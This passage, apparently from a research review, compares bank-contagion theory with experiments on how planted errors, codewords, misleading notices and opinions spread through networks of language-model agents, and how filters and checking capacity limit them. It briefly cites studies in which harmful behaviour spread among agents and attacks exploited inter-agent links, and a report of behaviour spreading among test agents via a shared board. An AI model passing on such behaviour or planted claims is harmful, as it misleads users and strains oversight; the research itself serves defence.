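Rong He's distinction also shows that diversifying takes extra work for agents. A bank can spread the same total lending across more borrowers, but an agent that needs five independent answers must have the work done five times. An operator that adds agents may therefore prefer to divide the work among them, which adds links without adding protection.

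### Spare capacity for checking

Voting protects an agent only when several others have answered the same question. Otherwise, someone has to check the output by running a test, consulting another agent or asking a person. The amount of checking a group can do in the time available is the closest match to the banks' spare funds because it can run out, unlike a voting agent's tolerance, which is the same for every question.

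Agents can share the work of checking, although they can't split an error between them. Suppose four teams of agents can each check 50 doubtful outputs an hour, and one team suddenly has 120. Alone, it would leave 70 unchecked that hour. If the other three are idle and the teams share the work equally, each checks 30 and none are left unchecked. Dense connections then help absorb the overload, as they do for banks facing a small shock.

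Now suppose the first team has 300 doubtful outputs and each of the others has 40. If the teams work separately, the first leaves 250 unchecked and the others leave none. If they pool their capacity of 200 and check in random order, the total left unchecked falls to 220, but that includes about half of every team's doubtful outputs. If a few unchecked errors are enough to ruin a team's work, all four teams fail instead of one. The five-bank example had the same trade-off after a large shock, when the complete network reduced depositors' losses but every bank failed.

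Pooling also requires the teams to trust each other's checks. If one team wrongly approves an output, the error reaches each of the others in full. If all the teams check with the same model, the fault that produced the errors may also keep the checks from catching them.

Checking capacity may not keep up with the amount of work that agents do. In the opinion column *Bot chargebacks, voyages, and AI liability*, Catalini argues that computing power lowers the cost of actions much faster than new tools lower the cost of verifying them. One concern in Reid and colleagues' 2026 report is that oversight becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. Neither source establishes how much spare capacity existing systems have, and without that number nobody can calculate a threshold like the one for banks.

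### Who bears the loss

Senior creditors in the bank model are the last to bear losses, but people who use agents are usually the first. According to *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a user typically pays a fee in advance and then bears any remaining risk that the agent will do the job badly. The agent often has no capital of its own to absorb the loss, and other agents have no obligation to share it.

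This limits one kind of contagion, as it does among weakly connected banks. But counting failed agents would then misrepresent the harm, since a wrong medical or legal answer can hurt people even if every agent keeps working normally.

*Quantifying Trust* proposes a standard for escrow, collateral and reimbursement, which would give agents something like a buffer. Catalini expects companies to compete on how willing they are to take responsibility for what their agents do, and notes that ElevenLabs already sells its voice agents with insurance. Such arrangements would protect users but also create financial links where none exist now. An insurer covering many agents that run on one model could face claims from all of them at once, which is the situation the bank models were designed for.

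### Gaps between groups

Small claims between weakly connected groups of banks limit the losses that one group can pass to the other. Sending fewer messages between two groups of agents makes an error less likely to cross, but an error that does cross is as large as before. If 1% of messages are false, 100 messages a day have a 63% chance of including at least one false one, and ten messages have a 10% chance. Protecting the groups therefore requires a check on the messages between them, such as a rule that no agent may act on an outside message without a second, independent source.

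Whether anyone can impose such a rule depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation that governs every agent can add a check wherever it likes, but on the open internet failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach.

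Even a complete gap between two groups of agents may not prevent them from failing together. Two banks that have no dealings with each other can fail together if they own the same bad assets. Two groups of agents that never exchange a message can likewise fail together if they run on the same model, and a map of the links would not show the risk in either case.

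## Experiments with networks of language-model agents

Researchers can plant a known mistake in a group of agents, change who reads whose messages, and count how many agents end up repeating it. To find a reversal like the one Acemoglu and colleagues proved for small and large shocks, they have to vary both the density of the network and the number of agents that start out wrong, because a mistake of fixed size can test only one side of a threshold. They also have to change density without creating or removing hubs, which have effects of their own.

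Early studies, first posted in 2024, mostly tested whether attackers could exploit the links between agents. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) summarise several of them in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. *Agent Smith* showed that harmful behaviour can spread among agents that meet in random pairs, and *NetSafe* reported that a group's shape and connectivity affect how well it withstands several kinds of attack. Li and colleagues, also in 2024, found that agents debating a question over fewer links could stay as accurate with less computing in the settings tested. Since then, researchers have also planted ordinary false statements, or let agents make their own mistakes, and measured how far the errors spread.

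### Removing links around one wrong agent

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to groups of six GPT-3.5 agents, each with its own role. The agents answered in order, and each read the answers of the earlier agents it was linked to. In the densest network, which had 15 links, every agent read all the earlier answers. Shen and colleagues then removed links at random until only a chain of five links was left.

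The researchers took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer became wrong. They also gave one agent the right answer to 500 questions that the group had got wrong. Both wrong and right answers spread more in denser networks. A wrong answer had up to 19% less effect in the chain than in the fully connected network, and a right answer had 10.5% more effect in the fully connected network than in the chain. Accuracy on the test was highest at intermediate densities.

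Their measure understates the difference because it divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links. The resulting weight is 0.45 for every agent in the full network and averages 0.80 in the chain. If both percentages are relative changes and an agent's place in the order doesn't matter, a wrong answer changed the outcome about 2.2 times as often in the full network as in the chain, and a right answer about twice as often. By this rough estimate, extra links spread right and wrong answers about equally well. Whether density helps a group would then depend on whether its members are more often right or wrong.

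Removing links at random does not deliberately create hubs, so this experiment comes close to varying density alone. But exactly one of the six agents was wrong each time, and the model, GPT-3.5, is several generations old. Stronger models may be harder to mislead, but they may also be more convincing when they are wrong.

### One false claim among six agents

Niu and colleagues gave every agent the same number of neighbours, so the networks had no hubs. They arranged six copies of the model grok-4.3 in a ring, in a network with four neighbours each, and in a complete network. The agents answered 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Each agent had private evidence with a stated reliability of between 74% and 90%. One agent, the seed, asserted the wrong answer, and its neighbours received that claim with a stated reliability of 80%. They could accept it, reject it or say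 they were unsure, and those who accepted it passed it on.

| Network | Neighbours per agent | Average number of neighbours the seed misled | Share of exposed neighbours misled | Share of the other five agents ever misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| Four neighbours each | 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| Complete | 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

The last column covers the 12 questions for which Niu and colleagues let the claim spread until it stopped.

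These numbers follow almost entirely from the design. In all 420 decisions, the model compared the stated reliabilities. Agents whose own evidence was 74% or 78% reliable accepted the claim, the agent at 80% was unsure, and the other three kept the right answer. Two of the six agents could therefore be misled on every question. Each neighbour of the seed was one of those two a third of the time, so a seed with five neighbours misled 1.67 agents on average and a seed with two misled 0.67. Niu and colleagues call this a controlled test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how readily agents pick up errors by themselves.

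Links also could not help in this design, because agents that kept the right answer did not send it to anyone and only the false claim could spread. The four agents with better evidence were the only ones to limit the damage, and they did so equally well at every density.

### A fixed message or a fixed budget

The paper's larger contribution is to calculate when agents can communicate enough to be accurate without letting errors multiply. To estimate accuracy, Niu and colleagues assume that each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and that these answers are independent. If each answer is right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy.

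For the spread of errors, they count how many new believers each believer creates. Let τ be the average number of times a believer exposes each neighbour to the claim before it is corrected, and q the chance that an exposed agent adopts it. With k neighbours, each believer creates qτk new ones, and the error dies out if that is below one. Any workable density must therefore satisfy

k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ),

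where k* is the number of neighbours that accuracy requires. In their example of 32 agents, τ is 0.12 and k* is 16. If q is one third, the upper limit is 25, so 16 to 24 neighbours will do. If q is two thirds, the limit is 12.5 and no density is both accurate and safe.

The upper limit depends on the assumption that a believer exposes every neighbour equally strongly, however many it has. Niu and colleagues also consider a sender with a fixed communication budget, b, which it divides among its neighbours. Each believer then creates qb new believers at any density. Bank simulation results also depend on whether loans stay the same size as banks make more of them or banks divide a fixed total among them.

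Niu and colleagues tested the theory in 21,000 simulated runs that did not use language models. With fixed exposure per link and q at one third, the chance that at least seven of the 32 agents came to believe the claim rose from 4.6% with 16 neighbours to 19.6% with 30. With a fixed budget, the chance still varied with density, between 16% and 28% when q was two thirds, although the theory gives the same growth rate at every density. A growth rate describes the start of an outbreak and does not determine how far it spreads in a small group.

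The two halves of the theory also make different assumptions about how agents respond to their neighbours. In the half about accuracy, an agent takes a vote among 17 answers, so one wrong answer will not change its mind. In the half about spreading, one neighbour's claim persuades an agent with probability q, however many others disagree. If agents voted, a single error would hardly spread, and there would be no reason for the upper limit on density. If they believed whatever they last read, extra neighbours would not add the accuracy that justifies the lower limit.

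In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a random codeword in one of five agents and recorded which others repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each network shape and estimated the chance that one agent's message would pass the codeword to one reader. It was 92% in a chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, and 37% in a complete network, where each reads the other four. If all four repeat the codeword, the reader picks it up with a probability of 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. Four times as many incoming links therefore produced roughly the same exposure, as if readers were dividing a limited amount of attention. This suggests that real models are closer to the fixed-budget assumption, though repeating a codeword is easier than believing a false claim.

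### Chains and loops

Xie and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links to predict whether an error will grow, as *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* does for interbank claims. An error grows at first if this eigenvalue, multiplied by the chance of transmission per link, exceeds the rate at which agents drop or correct it. A one-way chain has no loops, so its eigenvalue is zero and an error should never grow there. Yet the codeword reached 92% of agents in the chain by the last round, compared with 98% in the complete network and 100% in a star, where four agents communicate through a hub. Small losses at each step had little effect because the chain had only five agents.

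Other things fade faster along a chain. Zewen Liu's *Contagion Networks* (2026) tracked preferences for certain kinds of answer among three DeepSeek-chat agents that judged one another's work. A preference almost vanished along a chain, but when every agent judged the other two, all three agents' preferences grew stronger, with an estimated eigenvalue of about 1.39. The study varied density only in a very small group, and a preference need not be a mistake. Together with the codeword result, it suggests that how well a chain protects against spread depends heavily on what is spreading.

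### Hubs that spread errors and hubs that catch them

Xie and colleagues also planted an outdated notice about a data source that had supposedly moved. They used two software frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, with a manager agent directing three workers. When the notice started with the manager, every agent in both frameworks adopted it. When it started with a worker, an average of 9.7% of agents adopted it in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

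One worker makes up 25% of a group of four, so in many runs even the worker that received the notice cannot have counted as adopting it. In LangGraph the manager chooses which worker acts next, and a worker that never gets a turn cannot mislead anyone. The gap between manager and worker therefore does not show that managers notice their workers' mistakes.

Xie and colleagues planted the notice with one agent at the start of the work in six frameworks of three or four agents. The agents were connected in chains, stars or group chats in which everyone reads everything. In five frameworks, including some with a reviewer, all the agents adopted the notice, and in the sixth an average of 89% did. Because adoption was complete in nearly every framework, the results cannot be used to rank these shapes by safety. Frameworks with the same shape also differed widely in a separate experiment with deliberately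 misleading messages. CrewAI and LangGraph are both stars, but about 42% of CrewAI's final results contained the false claim, compared with nearly all of LangGraph's. Xie and colleagues do not name the language model behind the agents, which makes the figures harder to compare with other studies.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, let agents make their own errors rather than planting them. In a revised version of the paper, they compared a single agent with four ways of organising a group, in 260 combinations of arrangement, model and task. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in Minecraft. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's average success rates.

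| Arrangement | Who communicates | Success rate | Error amplification in the agents' working | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | Nobody; a final step joins the results | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other, in debate | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | A manager with workers, who also consult each other | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
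| Centralised | A manager with workers | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work came from failures of coordination, based on the text the agents produced while working. It does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates imply a range of 0.98 to 1.18. Once they accounted for other features of each arrangement, error amplification did not help predict performance.

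The arrangement with no links between agents still did worst. Its final step combined the agents' results without comparing them, so nothing could catch a mistake. In the centralised arrangement the manager cross-checked the workers' results, and in the decentralised one the agents challenged each other. Links therefore helped where they carried checks. But the arrangements differ in density, in whether they have a hub and in how much checking they do, so the comparison does not show how much each of these contributed.

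Manager agents contained errors in Kim and colleagues' experiments and spread them in Xie and colleagues' because the errors started with the workers in the first case and with the manager in the second. A manager that checks its workers can stop their mistakes, but no other agent checks the manager, so its own mistakes reach all the workers. Caccioli and colleagues' simulations of banks showed a similar contrast between the failure of a random bank and the failure of a highly connected one.

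Groups also tended to help more when tasks were hard. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents usually made results worse. Centralised groups did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse at planning. The comparison by task difficulty is the closest Kim and colleagues come to varying how common errors are, and it concerns the number of agents rather than the number of links. The statistical evidence for the effect of difficulty also weakened in a stricter test that accounted for the study having only six sets of tasks.

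### Checks with the links unchanged

Xie and colleagues tested a filter that reads each message before delivery, splits it into claims, and sends back any that contradict what it has already confirmed. The filter does not change the links between agents. The table gives the share of agents that held the false claim at the end.

| Framework | No filter | Light filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
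| LangGraph (star) | 80% | 18% | 4% |
| AutoGen (group chat) | 76% | 17% | 8% |

Switching from a star to a group chat changed the outcome by four points at most, while even the light filter lowered it by about 60 points. The filter is similar to capital in the bank models, where a bigger buffer could matter more than the arrangement of loans. The strict filter used about 57,600 tokens (the units of text that models process) for every usable result free of the false claim, and the light one used about 21,200.

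The filter helped little when it flagged false claims but let them through. In that setup, 3.1% of runs ended with a clean result, compared with 2.2% without any protection. A planted reviewer who comments on a mistake after everyone has read it may also help little.

Late correction was also harder. The number of rounds of work resting on the false claim rose from one when Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step to nearly four when they intervened at the sixth. Much of that increase is just the passing of time, but somebody has to redo each of those rounds.

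### Changing how many agents start

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, varied the network's density, its hubs and the number of agents involved at the start. They ran 1,000 agents on mistral:7b, a small model that anyone can download. Each agent acted as a social media user trying to maximise engagement. It saw a political post, learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, and decided whether to share it too.

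The agents formed three kinds of network: a random one with two contacts each on average, a random one with five, and one with hubs. Baumann and Starnini picked some agents at random to share a post at first. They tried 12 starting fractions of agents for each of four posts, with 100 runs each, and looked for the fraction at which the post reached at least half of the agents.

For three posts, this took the fewest starters in the network with hubs and the most in the sparse random network, so extra links made spreading easier. But the fourth post, which supported a universal right to own a gun, needed more starters in the denser random network (about 6% of agents) than in the sparse one (about 3%).

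Baumann and Starnini explain the exception by measuring how individual agents respond. When an agent followed three accounts and one had shared a post, the agent shared the gun post 82% of the time and each of the other posts at most 23% of the time. When it followed ten accounts and two had shared, it shared each post at most 1% of the time. Most agents in the sparse network follow only a few accounts, so one sharer was often enough to make an agent share the gun post. Extra links removed this vulnerability to a single sharer, as extra debtors remove a bank's vulnerability to a single default in Gai and Kapadia's model.

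The gun post results may show the reversal that bank theorists describe: the denser network seems to resist a few starters better but let the post travel further once there are enough of them. In a random network with an average of two contacts per agent, about a fifth of the agents lie outside the largest connected group, so a post cannot reach them from inside it. The gun post's cascade jumped to about 73% of agents on this network. With an average of five contacts, more than 99% of agents belong to that group. Baumann and Starnini do not present the result this way, and this reading rests on one post out of four.

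Their measurements also bear on how the threshold moves as networks get denser.

| Contacts | Share of contacts needed for an even chance of sharing | Number of contacts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | About 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12 to 18 |

Agents with more contacts need to see more of them share a post before sharing it themselves, but a smaller proportion. This behaviour falls between the model of Blume and colleagues, in which a node fails once a fixed number of its neighbours have failed, and that of Gai and Kapadia, in which the threshold is a fixed proportion. If 10% of all agents share a post, an agent with 20 contacts sees two sharers on average, far fewer than it needs, while an agent with 152 sees about 15 and may well share the post too. The tipping point for these agents falls as the number of contacts grows, whereas majority voters tip at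 one half at any density. This would make very dense networks easier to tip with a moderately large initial group of sharers.

Still, sharing an opinion is different from making an error. The agents were told to seek engagement, could not take back a post, and never met anyone arguing the other side. The method could apply to errors too, because simulations based on the measured responses closely matched the full runs with language models. Researchers could measure how single agents respond to false factual claims, then calculate the outcome at many densities and starting numbers without running every group.

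### When every agent leans the same way

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, changed their confidence in a claim after reading another agent's opinion. He used 73,080 such exchanges to estimate each model's rule for updating its beliefs, then simulated populations of 10,000 agents following those rules. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the difference in final beliefs. Populations based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims on every network he tried.

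The cause was that agents tended to become slightly more convinced after each exchange, and nothing offset the increase. If average confidence rises by one percentage point per round, a group that starts at 30% reaches certainty after 70 rounds, regardless of which agents talk to each other. Some agents also moved away from the opinion they had just read, or ended up more extreme than either side of the exchange, which simple averaging cannot produce.

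This is like a shock that hits every bank at once. In Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson's simulations, density did not change the effect of such a shock when every bank had the same number of links. Dhayalkar did not test how one agent's mistake spreads, so his result is compatible with the finding that density affects that spread.

The title also overstates what the comparison shows. In the classical theory, agents repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions, and his measure, algebraic connectivity, predicts how quickly they reach agreement. When that averaging preserves the group's mean, every connected network ends up at its starting average, so connectivity would be a poor predictor of the final belief in the classical theory too. The bias does depart from that theory. A designer would have to correct it in the model or the wording of messages, because rewiring the group would not remove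 it.

### Whether any experiment could detect a reversal

The table sets out what each study varied.

| Study | Agents | What spread | Density varied separately from hubs? | Number or size of errors varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 6 | One wrong or right answer | Largely, by removing links at random | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Up to 9 | The agents' own errors | No | Not directly; tasks and models differed in difficulty and skill |
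| Xie and colleagues | 3 to 5 | A codeword or an outdated notice | No | No, only where the error started |
| *Contagion Networks* | 3 | Preferences | Only a chain against a complete network | No |
| Niu and colleagues | 6 | One false claim | Yes | No |
| Baumann and Starnini | 1,000 | Political posts | Yes | Yes, but opinions rather than errors |
| Dhayalkar | 10,000, simulated | Confidence in true and false claims | Varied overall connectivity | No single error to vary |

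No experiment with factual errors yet appears to vary both the density of links and the number of errors. Studies that plant a single error mostly find that extra links spread it further, as a threshold model predicts when extra links bring no benefit. These studies don't show whether the same links would help or do more harm with a different number of errors.

A suitable experiment could use as few as 100 agents. Researchers could compare networks where each agent has 5 neighbours with networks where each has 11, ask questions with checkable answers, and let both right and wrong agents send messages. The runs could start with 1, 40 or 60 wrong agents. If the agents behaved like majority voters, the denser network should correct more errors at 40 and spread more at 60. If they behaved like Baumann and Starnini's agents, the denser network might do worse even at 40.

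### Agents in use

Experiments use small groups of agents, give them invented or standard test questions, and stop after a few rounds. Agents that companies deploy run for longer and use tools, but operators rarely run two versions of a network side by side. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that behaviour had spread among OpenAI's test agents through a shared message board in July. The investigation did not compare networks, so it cannot show whether density affected the spread.

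Operators could produce better evidence by studying ordinary changes to their systems. For example, a company that restricts which agents can read a shared log could compare how far mistakes spread before and after the change, much as Paddrik and colleagues did with Pennsylvania's banks. The comparison would be convincing only if the models, tasks and amount of checking stayed the same.
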